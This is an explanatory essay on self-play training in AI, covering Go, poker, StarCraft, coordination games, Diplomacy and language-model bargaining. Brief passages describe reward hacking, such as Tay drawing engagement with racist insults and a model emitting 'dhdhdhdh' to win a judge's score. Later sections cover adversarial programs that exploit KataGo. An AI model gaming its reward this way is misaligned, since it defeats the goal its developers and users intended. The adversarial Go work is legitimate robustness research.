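# Self-play outside closed games, and who judges what is new and interesting

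## What is self-play, and why might it fail in art, science and strategy?

Self-play is a way of training artificial intelligence in which a system improves through contests or exchanges with current or past copies of itself. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned in part by playing against itself, and in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built a backgammon program that reached expert level the same way. The best-known success came in October 2017, when Google's DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that studied no human games. It won 100 games to nil against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the method a little more widely,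 as repeated improvement against "a distribution of evolving opponents", which can include other agents as well as copies of the learner.

Language models have renewed interest in self-play because they learn from text that people wrote, and the supply of such text is finite. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* calls the need for ever more data a fundamental bottleneck and proposes to avoid it by having a model play against itself. If that worked in fiction, research or diplomacy as it did in Go, machines might surpass the best people there too. But a short story, unlike a game of Go, doesn't end with a score that a model could learn from.

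### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses what to do. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, but "take the bus if it is raining, otherwise cycle" is also a policy. A *reward* is the number that training is meant to raise, which for a commuter might be minutes saved. *Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error, in which training makes the choices that led to high rewards more frequent, much as a commuter who tries different routes ends up taking the quick ones.

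In self-play, a system learns by playing against a copy of itself. A tennis player who could play her exact double would always have an opponent of the right strength, and the double would use any new trick of hers against her the next day. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, described this pressure to Quanta Magazine: "anytime you discover a small thing, your opponent immediately uses it against you".

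The reward can come from a verifier, a human judge or a model judge. A *verifier* is a program that decides whether an answer is correct. For a language model, it might be a proof checker, or a program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the right one. A *human judge* is a person whose verdict serves as the reward or as the final test. A *model judge* is a trained model that scores results in the person's place, for example by predicting the mark a teacher would give an essay. One common type, the *reward model*, learns to predict which of two results people prefer. Lower cost is a large part of the appeal of model judges. In a blog post, the venture capital firm Amplify Partners calls it foolish to try to scale human labelling to millions of examples, and points out that developers already train reward models on feedback from AI instead.

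*Reward hacking* means raising the score without raising the quality that the score should track. A commuter who tries only to minimize travel time, for example, may start running red lights. Microsoft ran into this problem in March 2016, when it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to engage people. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta that racist insults turned out to be the best way to engage them. Microsoft withdrew the bot in less than a day.

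To keep a policy from drifting this way, trainers often penalize it for moving away from where it began. The usual measure of that distance is the *KL divergence*, which is the sum, over all possible choices, of each choice's probability under the new policy times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Suppose the commuter used to take the bus and her bicycle equally often and now takes the bus nine days in ten. Her divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If her habits hadn't changed, it would be zero, and if she had started making a choice that her old policy never made, it would be infinite. The trainer subtracts some multiple of this number from the reward, so that the policy changes only where the gain outweighs the penalty. The penalty discourages a strange good story as much as an equally strange bad one.

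### A game of Go and a short story

Go is a *closed game*, meaning that fixed rules allow a known set of moves and decide the result. The board has 361 points, and at each turn a player puts a stone on a free one or passes, with a few moves forbidden. When the game ends, a program can work out who won in a small fraction of a second, using negligible electricity. In chess, AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, received a reward of plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. A program can therefore play a million games of either and get an undisputed result from each.

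When the task is to write a short story worth reading, almost any sequence of words is a candidate, including forms that no one has tried. Fiction is an *open-ended domain*, meaning that it has no fixed list of possible results and no rule that scores them. Researchers have also proposed formal definitions of open-endedness, based on how novel and how learnable the results are to an observer. Readers judge a story, and the judgment depends on the reader. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built superhuman poker programs, says that in 2017 he was more than 90% confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. He still regards such a novel as a great sign of intelligence. When his interviewer, Francois Chaubard, asked "thought-provoking to whom?", Brown granted that it was a fair question.

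Brown also thinks current models can probably already write pretty thought-provoking short stories. The worry about self-play still applies to machines that write well, because it concerns what score they would be raising if they kept improving after human examples could no longer guide them.

Having people judge stories is slow and expensive. Suppose a story is 3,000 words long, and a reader reads 250 words a minute and is paid $15 an hour. Each judgment then takes twelve minutes and costs $3. Having a million stories judged once each would take 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work for one person, and cost $3 million. These figures are assumptions, but even if any one of them were off by a factor of ten, judging a story would still take far more time and money than scoring a game of Go. Some judgments also take longer than the reading itself, since a reader may not know until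 the following week whether she still thinks about the story.

### Correct, new and interesting

A judge can ask whether a result is correct, whether it is new, and whether it is interesting. The answers can differ, which matters a good deal here, though people often conflate the questions.

A result can be correct, new or interesting without being either of the other two. That 7 × 8 = 56 is correct, but it is neither new nor interesting. A page of random letters is new in the strict sense that nobody could have predicted it from what came before, but it asserts nothing that could be correct, and no one would want to read it. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map is only interesting. Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that it is wrong, and a student who handed it in today would be offering nothing new, but it is still worth studying because its central technique was later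 used in the proof that succeeded.

How much each question matters also depends on the field. "Is it correct?" barely applies to most fiction, but all three questions matter in research. In strategy, the nearest thing to correctness is whether the plan works, and often nobody can check that beforehand.

Making tasks harder doesn't necessarily make them interesting. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), a podcast interview, Brown imagined self-play in mathematics as a contest between two models, one setting hard questions and the other trying to solve them. The first could simply ask for products of 30-digit numbers. Such problems are very hard for language models, and a verifier can check the answers at once, but endless practice on them would not be the kind of progress anyone wanted. Rewarding the setter most when the solver succeeds half the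 time, to keep tasks neither too easy nor too hard, doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Brown's examples, which Amplify Partners reports, the setter can flip a coin and ask which side it landed on. The success rate then stays at one half indefinitely, and the solver learns nothing.

A result is new only in relation to other results. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has observed that if you ask a language model ten times to reflect on a chapter of a book, every answer looks reasonable but all ten are alike. He complained that "the distribution of it is quite terrible", as quoted by thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. A judge who saw the answers one at a time would pass them all and miss the repetition.

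### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the case against self-play outside closed games goes as follows.

1. Self-play improves a system only as fast, and only as accurately, as something can score its results.
2. Closed games score themselves: the rules give a verdict at once and at almost no cost.
3. In art, science and real-world strategy, no rule scores the result.
4. What remains is human judgement, which is slow.

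Therefore self-play in art, science and real-world strategy will be slow or will go astray.

Premise 1 is about the accuracy of verdicts as much as their speed. A Go program trained on instant verdicts that always favoured the player with more stones in the corners would quickly become very good at filling corners rather than at winning Go.

Under Premise 3, rules can still settle parts of the work. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. In practical affairs, the first difficulty is stating the goal. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a self-driving car, whose objective would have to cover promptness, obedience to the law and the value of human life in uncertain situations. Even when the goal is clear, results can be slow to arrive. In drug discovery, which Brown mentioned to Latent Space, finding out whether a new drug extends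 human life without terrible side effects takes a very long time, however quickly a model proposed it.

Premise 4 combines two claims, that people judge slowly and that nothing faster can replace them. Someone could easily accept the first and deny the second.

Trainers can wait for human verdicts or use a fast substitute. Waiting limits training to the speed of reading, or of clinical trials, which is slow compared with Go but not necessarily compared with human novelists, who have always had to wait for readers. A substitute is faster, but training then pushes the policy towards whatever the substitute overrates. Karpathy's example, in the notes by thezvi, is a model judge that happens to give a high mark to the string "dhdhdhdh". A model trained against that judge for long enough starts to produce that string.

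Trainers might also drop the judge and let the system talk to itself. *Self-Play By Analogy*, a forum post whose author claims only a relative outsider's knowledge of AI, predicts that this would end badly too. A group of people shut away with a chess set should converge on roughly the strategies that everyone else uses, because weak play loses. A group shut away with a language develops a dialect, because nothing penalises the drift. A group shut away with its opinions tends to become more extreme, since its members hear mostly arguments for what they already believed, and a model training on its own output would likewise have only the arguments it began with. The author is unsure how far this last analogy carries over. The prediction also applies only to self-play with no outside check, and the author expects that an AI whose ideas could be tested against the world could self-play productively.

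### Researchers who have voiced the worry

Researchers raised versions of this concern almost as soon as AlphaZero appeared. Domingos told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that "games are a very, very unusual thing", and he doubted that the ideas would generalise readily. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw a huge gap between the AI of the day and the creative exploration of ideas. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on robot arms, objected that all the successes had come in settings that a computer can simulate perfectly, whereas screwing on a bottle cap takes practice in the real world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar distinction between a true model of an environment and a learned estimate of one. Finn and Bengio were worried about whether the learner has anywhere realistic to practise, which is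 slightly different from the four premises, but the two problems compound because a contest that nobody can stage produces no result to score.

The same article described StarCraft II, a war video game with hidden information, as one that AI still couldn't win. Brown has since listed StarCraft among the successes of self-play. In the same remark, quoted by Amplify Partners, he says that self-play works for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, but is "so much harder to use in real world domains".

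Brown explained his reasons at more length on the Latent Space podcast in June 2025. In two-player zero-sum games, he said, self-play converges on a policy that no opponent can beat on average, which is clearly what the designer wants in chess or Go. Outside such games, that defensive policy is no longer useful, and the designer has to decide what to reward instead. When a host asked what the new objective should be, Brown said it was a good question that a lot of people were thinking about.

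In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Roytburg (2025) covered for *Fortune*, Karpathy said that large language models had no equivalent of self-play. He wondered why one model couldn't set another increasingly hard problems. Amplify Partners cites a few academic attempts at this but judges that none has come near industrial scale or reliability.

Brown himself stops short of the argument's conclusion. On the same podcast, he said he was surprised by how many people think reasoning models can succeed only where answers are easy to verify. His counterexample, which he called an "existence proof", was Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes research reports, a task with no simple measure of success. But his explanation of how the tool improves still depends on human judgment. Users can tell a good report from a mediocre one, and he thinks that signal is enough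 to make the next model better.

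## Why does self-play work in Go, chess and poker?

Self-play works in these games in large part because the winner can be determined instantly and with very little computation, but that can't be the whole explanation. The result of a game doesn't show which of two hundred moves deserved the credit. How informative it is also depends on the opponent, and a player that has learned to beat a copy of itself may still lose to others. The programs that mastered backgammon, Go and poker had to deal with both problems, and some did so incompletely.

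### From backgammon to Go

Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, used a neural network to estimate the chance of each possible result from a given position. After every turn, training moved the previous estimate a little towards the current one, and at the end of the game it moved the last estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, this carried information about wins and losses back to the estimates for opening positions.

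By 1993 the program had played 1.5 million games against itself and was only slightly weaker than the best human players. It also changed how experts play certain opening rolls, such as 4-1. They used to make a risky move called slotting, but TD-Gammon chose a quieter one. Tournament players tried it, and within a few years slotting had disappeared from tournaments. A version given only the raw board reached intermediate level, but the stronger versions also used features that human experts had designed, such as a measure of how well a player was blocking the other side.

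AlphaGo Zero used no such features. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a loop built around a single neural network. Given a position and the moves leading up to it, the network outputs a probability for every move, written p, and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

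Before each move, the program runs a tree search, trying out possible continuations in 1,600 simulations that take about 0.4 seconds in total. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that have done well in earlier simulations, or that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the program includes this estimate in the running average of every move on the path. Promising moves therefore get more simulations. The share of simulations that passed through each available move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than p did, because they take into account what might follow.

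The program chooses its move according to π and plays both sides in this way until both pass, one side's position is hopeless, or the game reaches a maximum length. It then scores the board. The label z is +1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move, and −1 for every position in which the loser was. Finally, training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

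l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalizes wrong forecasts of the winner. If the network forecasts v = 0.6 for a player who loses (z = −1), the penalty is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. If it had forecast −0.6, the penalty would be 0.16.

The term −π·log p penalizes the network for giving moves different probabilities from those the search gave them. Suppose the search gave 80% to one move and 20% to another, while the network had proposed 30% and 70%. The penalty is −(0.8 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.7), or about 1.03. If the network had matched the search exactly, the penalty would have been about 0.50, the lowest possible value for that position. The difference of 0.53 is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

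The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant, c = 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which tend to appear when a network memorizes its training games instead of learning something general from them.

The retrained network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better games to train on. Because z comes from the rules of Go, the system does not learn only from its own estimates, which was the danger for the isolated group in *Self-Play By Analogy*. Late in a game, some simulations also reach finished positions, which the program scores by the rules instead of using the network's estimate. Accurate estimates can therefore form near the end of the game first and spread backwards from there, much as they did in TD-Gammon.

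Silver and colleagues ran this loop for about three days and 4.9 million games. That is roughly 19 games a second, or more than 13,000 in the twelve minutes a person might need to judge one short story. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same time limits as the match against Lee Sedol. AlphaZero later used a similar loop to reach superhuman strength in chess.

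The researchers also trained an identical network to imitate moves from human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Search also mattered a great deal. A later, larger version of the full program was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, while its network without search was rated 3,055. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games.

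### An opponent of the right strength

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's games looked like a human beginner's, with both sides greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours, they showed an understanding of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute this steady progress to the opponent improving along with the learner, which raised the quality of the games each round.

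An equal opponent is useful because the result of a game between equals carries one bit of information, the most a win-or-lose result can carry. If the learner loses 99 games out of 100, the average result carries only about 0.08 bits, because a loss was nearly certain whatever it tried. Even odds aren't enough on their own, as Brown's coin-flip example showed. They help in Go because the result depends on the moves, so the winner's choices were, on average, slightly better than the loser's.

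Self-play produces this kind of curriculum automatically, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) had to build one by hand in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They wanted to train a new network to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, but a network with random weights loses to KataGo almost every time. So they first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

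AlphaGo Zero still needed safeguards. A newly trained network replaced the current best one in generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it, so that a weaker network wouldn't be promoted by luck. The program also added random noise to the network's move proposals, because games between two copies that always preferred the same moves would never expose the flaws in those moves.

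### Why beating a copy can help against everyone else

For games with two players and strictly opposed interests, a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 identifies something worth aiming for. Let x be one player's strategy and y the other's, where a strategy may be a lottery over moves, and let A be a table of what the first player wins for each pair of moves. The first player then wins x·Ay on average, and the second loses the same amount. The minimax theorem is the equation

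max over x of (min over y of x·Ay) = min over y of (max over x of x·Ay).

On the left, the first player has to reveal her lottery before her opponent chooses a reply, and on the right, the opponent has to reveal his first. Since the two sides are equal, a player is no worse off for revealing a well-chosen lottery. Each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. A pair of such strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only her own strategy. If the players swap sides equally often, a player who follows her equilibrium strategy on each side can't lose on average.

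In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick rock, paper or scissors at random, each a third of the time. A perfect player of Go or chess wouldn't need to randomize, because neither side hides anything. A perfect poker player would, because if she bet only on good hands, her opponents could tell from a bet that her hand was good.

The theorem guarantees that these strategies exist, but self-play may fail to find them. Suppose a learner begins with rock, and each new version is the best reply to the one before. The versions then cycle through paper, scissors and rock forever. Each version always beats the one before it but would lose every game to an opponent who knew its move. Researchers measure this weakness as *exploitability*, the average amount that the best possible opponent would win when playing each side half the time. Here it stays at 1, the maximum, no matter how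 long training lasts.

Now let each new version be the best reply to the average of all earlier versions, a method from 1951 known as *fictitious play*. If the learner repeats its last throw whenever two replies are equally good, it plays rock once, then paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, paper twelve times and scissors fifteen times. Its latest throw is as easy to beat as ever. But a player who picked at random from all the throws so far would become steadily harder to beat:

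| Games so far | Rock / paper / scissors | What the best reply wins per game against this mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 / 3 / 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 / 3 / 6 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 / 15 / 6 | 0.16 |
| 46 | 10 / 15 / 21 | 0.13 |

A more general result covers *no-regret* learners. A player's *regret* is how much better she would have scored by using the best single strategy in every game, against the same opposing moves. In the example, both copies always make the same throw, so all 46 games are draws. Playing rock every time would have won 21 games and lost 15, so the regret is 6, or 0.13 per game. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per game shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does.

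Let two no-regret learners play T games against each other, and let R₁ and R₂ be their regrets and x̄ and ȳ their average strategies. Then

max over x of x·Aȳ − min over y of x̄·Ay = (R₁ + R₂)/T.

The players' actual winnings cancel out of this equation. Whatever one player won the other lost, so the winnings enter R₁ with a minus sign and R₂ with a plus sign. The left side is the total that perfect opponents could gain against the two average strategies, which is twice the exploitability. The right side shrinks towards zero, so the average strategies approach equilibrium. The cancellation requires two players with exactly opposed interests, and adding a third player breaks it.

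Poker programs made direct use of this result. *Scalability-enhancing techniques* (Farina, 2023) describes *counterfactual regret minimization*, which places a small regret-minimizing learner at every decision point, such as holding a pair of nines after the opponent has raised, and lets the two sides' learners play each other. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁵ positions in its game tree, far too many to handle one by one. Libratus, which Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore computed a rough strategy for a simplified game and refined it during play. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four of the best specialists in this form of poker. It beat all four, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must post before the cards are dealt.

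Averaging many players is awkward when they are large neural networks. Partly for that reason, and partly because naive self-play is known to cycle, researchers spent a decade building specialized algorithms for games with hidden information. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that simpler methods would do as well. *Policy-gradient* methods just shift a policy's probabilities towards choices that earned more reward. The researchers compared three of them with four more specialized algorithms over 7,000 training runs. The games were a bluffing dice game and four versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players can't see each other's pieces. All five were small enough that exploitability could be calculated exactly, so the comparison didn't depend on which opponents the researchers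 chose.

None of the specialized algorithms outperformed the generic ones, and most did clearly worse. A likely reason is that the generic methods also reward some randomness and limit how far the policy moves in one step. One of them subtracts two KL penalties, for distance from a fixed reference policy and from the policy's previous version. In rock-paper-scissors, a pull towards random play can make strategies spiral inward instead of circling endlessly, so that the latest strategy itself settles down. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are much alike, that only one method represented each older family, and that longer training might have changed the ranking. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that self-play with hidden information always needs elaborate algorithms.

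### Spinning tops

Cycles also occur in games that clearly reward skill. One chess player's opening may do well against a second player's and badly against a third's, although all three players are about equally good. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top, with the strongest strategies at the top and the weakest at the bottom. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The middle is wide because there are many ways to play at an average level. The shape narrows towards the top because the best players win through skill more than through style.

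Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be very wide. In a long game, each player can follow one of a set of numbered strategies and use her early moves to signal its number. Once both players know both numbers, they look up in an agreed table which strategy is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can assign the wins in any way, so it can contain a cycle in which every strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go for at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. No person would play like this, but the construction shows how much room a game has for cycles, and a training algorithm lacks the common sense that keeps people away from strange strategies.

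The picture explains why training may need a population of opponents. Suppose there are only three styles at some skill level, and they beat one another in a circle. A learner that only has to beat its latest copy can cycle through them forever, but one that has to beat all three must find something better than any of them. Wider levels require more opponents, and the narrow levels near the tip require few.

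To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 computer players for each of several games, including some that tried to lose. A simple learning algorithm then repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among strategies, but populations above a certain size, which varied by game, reached the strongest strategy in almost every experiment. Some games theorists invented for study behaved differently. In Blotto, where players divide their troops among several battlefields, the number of strategies a player has to mix keeps growing with skill.

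These tests covered samples of strategies and included Go only on a 3×3 board, so they support the picture but don't establish it for the full game. AlphaGo Zero also succeeded by training against a single opponent, its own best version so far, and Silver and colleagues saw none of the oscillations that earlier work had led them to expect. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search and a suitable network design let such programs start at a high level of skill, where the spinning top is already narrow.

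### Where closed games were still difficult

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, learned to imitate human games before it learned from self-play. Under Premise 2, StarCraft II should have been as easy to learn from as Go, because it has fixed rules and the computer declares a winner at the end of every game. But a player has to gather resources, build factories and train an army before they can win. A program that gives random orders seldom gets that far, so it would have learned little from its early results.

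AlphaStar's developers also gave it a league of opponents, made up of past versions and *exploiters*, agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. An exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. If it has one trick that works, the main players have to learn to counter it, so beating players like themselves isn't enough. In terms of the spinning top, exploiters help cover more of the styles at a given skill level.

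KataGo shows what can happen without them. It learned through self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues trained a network solely to beat it. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo searched ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

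The same adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by being good at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned how to exploit it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

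In December 2022, KataGo's developers began trying to repair the weakness by starting a small fraction of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the trick was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different form of the same trick to win 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo, which again searched 4,096 positions per move.

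Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined more ambitious defences. They found that:

- More than twice as much of this special training wasn't enough. A new adversary won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when that version searched 65,536 positions per move.
- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a program that could beat all the earlier attackers. A newly trained one still won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move, after using less than 5% as much computing as the defence had.
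- A program built on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, fell to the same type of attack.

The defences did make KataGo harder to attack, particularly when it searched deeply, and it may have improved since May 2024. But none of them taught it an idea that amateurs pick up quickly. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause and consider self-play itself a likely one. A program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

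This also counts somewhat against the spinning-top picture. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the cycle spans very different levels of skill. In the simplest version of the picture, every strategy at a higher level beats every strategy below it, which is false here. Czarnecki and colleagues have a looser version in which each group of strategies only has to be better as a whole than the group below it, and that version might still hold.

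For Premise 1, this means an accurate score isn't enough. The rules would have scored a lost ring of stones correctly every time, but KataGo's training games didn't contain enough of those positions for the score to correct its judgement of them. The minimax theorem doesn't rule out such a weakness, because it guarantees safety only to a player at equilibrium, and a superhuman program can still be far from equilibrium.

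### The properties that made success possible

Go, chess and poker share nearly all of the following properties:

- The rules decide every finished game exactly, and applying them costs almost nothing compared with playing.
- A program can simulate the game perfectly, including the consequences of a move that it is only considering. In poker it has to reason about cards it can't see, but it knows the deck and the odds.
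- There are two sides and the game is zero-sum, so a strategy that no opponent can beat on average exists.
- Copies of the learner provide opponents of equal strength at every stage. Training may still have to add variety, through randomness, a population or exploiters.
- A beginner's games already contain something to learn from. Where they don't, as in StarCraft, human examples can provide a start.
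- Games are short enough, and independent enough of one another, for a system to play millions of them.
- The standard of success never changes. A winning move in Go counts for just as much the thousandth time someone plays it as it did the first time.

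## Why is self-play weaker in negotiation, diplomacy and other real-world strategy?

The guarantee behind self-play in poker and Go requires two sides with exactly opposed interests. Negotiations, alliances and business deals often involve more than two parties, and those parties usually share some interests. A strategy that does very well with a copy of itself can then do badly with everyone else.

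### A kitchen with two conventions

Suppose a cook and a waiter can meet at a counter or at a door to hand over bowls of soup. Each has to choose a place without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how many bowls they serve in an hour:

| | Waiter goes to the counter | Waiter goes to the door |
|---|---|---|
| Cook goes to the counter | 10 | 0 |
| Cook goes to the door | 0 | 8 |

Both players want the same thing, but the game has three Nash equilibria. In one they always meet at the counter, and in another they always meet at the door. In the third, each goes to the counter with probability 4/9 and to the door otherwise. They average only 4.4 bowls this way, but neither can do better by changing alone.

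Suppose a program learns by playing both roles. If it currently goes to the counter with probability p, going to the counter earns 10p on average and going to the door earns 8(1 − p), so the counter is better whenever p is above 4/9. A program that starts by choosing at random will therefore end up always going to the counter, while one that starts by going to the door more than 5/9 of the time will end up always going there.

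Suppose the program has settled on the counter. With its copy, it serves ten bowls an hour. But the people in this restaurant go to the door nine times out of ten, so with them it serves only 0.1 × 10 = 1 bowl an hour. A program that went to the door would serve 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. More self-play won't help, because the program already has the highest possible self-play score, and that score doesn't measure how well it works with people.

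This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. If such a game has several equilibria, the players can take their strategies from different ones and still get the same average result. In the kitchen, the choice of equilibrium is a *convention*, like driving on the left, and a program that practises alone can't find out which convention people follow.

A third player causes a different problem. Suppose three people divide ten coins by majority vote. Any two of them can split the coins and leave the third with nothing, however cleverly she plays. She needs an ally, and whether she finds one depends on what the others expect of her.

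### Programs that cooperate only with themselves

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can give each other only a few hints, about colour or number, so good players use a hint to convey more than it literally states. Two copies of a program might settle on a code in which "this card is red" means "play your newest card". The code works between the copies but fails with a partner who thinks the hint is about the red card. In Overcooked, a video game, players prepare and deliver soup together in a cramped kitchen and have to work out who fetches what and who gives way.

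*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) cites experiments on Hanabi and Overcooked in which policies learned through self-play often failed to carry over to cooperation with others. Even two Hanabi programs trained separately by the same method can each score well with a copy of itself and badly with each other. In the Overcooked experiments, which Micah Carroll and colleagues published in 2019, agents trained with a model of human behaviour did better with real people than agents trained only with themselves.

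Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who write their orders in secret each turn and reveal them together. An army often needs another's support to advance, so a player without allies seldom gets far. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal through their moves. In 2021, a group at Facebook (now Meta) that included Noam Brown trained a program on no-press Diplomacy without any human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game its play was incompatible with that of programs first trained on human games. The researchers concluded that self-play alone might be insufficient.

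As with KataGo, an accurate score wasn't enough to prevent this failure, because the score came only from games the system played against copies of itself. Slow judgement can't explain the failure, because the rules give an exact score for a seven-player game just as they do for a two-player one.

### Anchoring self-play to human play

The same line of research found a remedy, which was to keep self-play but tie it to human behaviour. The researchers first trained a network to imitate recorded human games, which gave them a human-like policy, τ. The program then looks for the policy π that maximizes

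(expected value of π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ).

The second term is the KL divergence between the new policy and the human-like one, and λ sets how heavily it is penalized. With λ = 0, this is ordinary self-play. With a very large λ, the program imitates people, including their mistakes.

In the kitchen, τ goes to the counter 10% of the time and to the door 90% of the time. A policy that always goes to the counter has a divergence from τ of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, and one that always goes to the door has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. With λ = 5, meeting at the counter is now worth 10 − 5 × 2.30 = −1.5, and meeting at the door is worth 8 − 5 × 0.11 = 7.5, so the door is the better choice. With a human-like partner, the best policy under this objective goes to the door about 97% of the time, which is slightly more often than humans do. The pair serves 7.0 bowls an hour, compared with 6.6 for two people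 working together.

The drawback is that it will hardly ever try the counter, where they could serve ten, even though people might happily switch if someone explained the advantage.

The method worked well in Diplomacy. In 2022, two versions of Diplodocus, a no-press program trained this way, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both averaged higher scores than every person who had played more than two games. Later that year, Meta's researchers published Cicero, which also negotiated in English. Its language model had learned from the messages in more than 40,000 human games. A separate planning component, anchored to human play, predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's, and the language model wrote messages based on that plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero averaged more than twice its human opponents' average score. It ranked in the top 10% of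 those who had played more than one game, a strong result but far from AlphaGo Zero's dominance in Go.

No human judges scored any of this training, but people had already played thousands of games from which a program could learn their conventions.

### When language models practised bargaining alone

Liao and colleagues found that self-play can also carry over to people without an explicit anchor. They used a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items and can score at most ten. After exchanging messages, each player privately submits a list of what they will take. Both players score if the two lists add up exactly to the whole collection, and otherwise both get nothing. A program can check the lists instantly, although the conversation can take any course.

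The researchers made the game cooperative or competitive by changing the reward. If a player's share was worth X to her and the other player's share was worth Y to him, her reward was X in the original game, X + Y in the cooperative version and X − Y in the strictly competitive one. In each round of training, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. Most experiments had ten rounds. The researchers also collected 1,175 games between the models and crowd workers, whom they paid mainly according to the points they scored.

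| Average score | Before self-play | Best after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Original game, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative game, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative game, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Scores rose by a factor of 14 to 17 in self-play and 2.5 to 6 in games with people. GPT-4 without this training averaged 4.3 in the original game and 8.8 in the cooperative one when playing with a copy of itself.

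These gains carried over largely because the untrained model was so bad at the game. It reached a valid deal with a copy of itself only 6.8% of the time, and its attempts often failed because it invented items or contradicted what it had just agreed. Following the rules and remembering what was agreed help with any partner. After training, the model reached a deal with its copy in 96.4% of original games and 91.0% of cooperative ones. With people, the rate rose from 13.3% to 76.5% in the original game and from 32.7% to 64.0% in the cooperative one.

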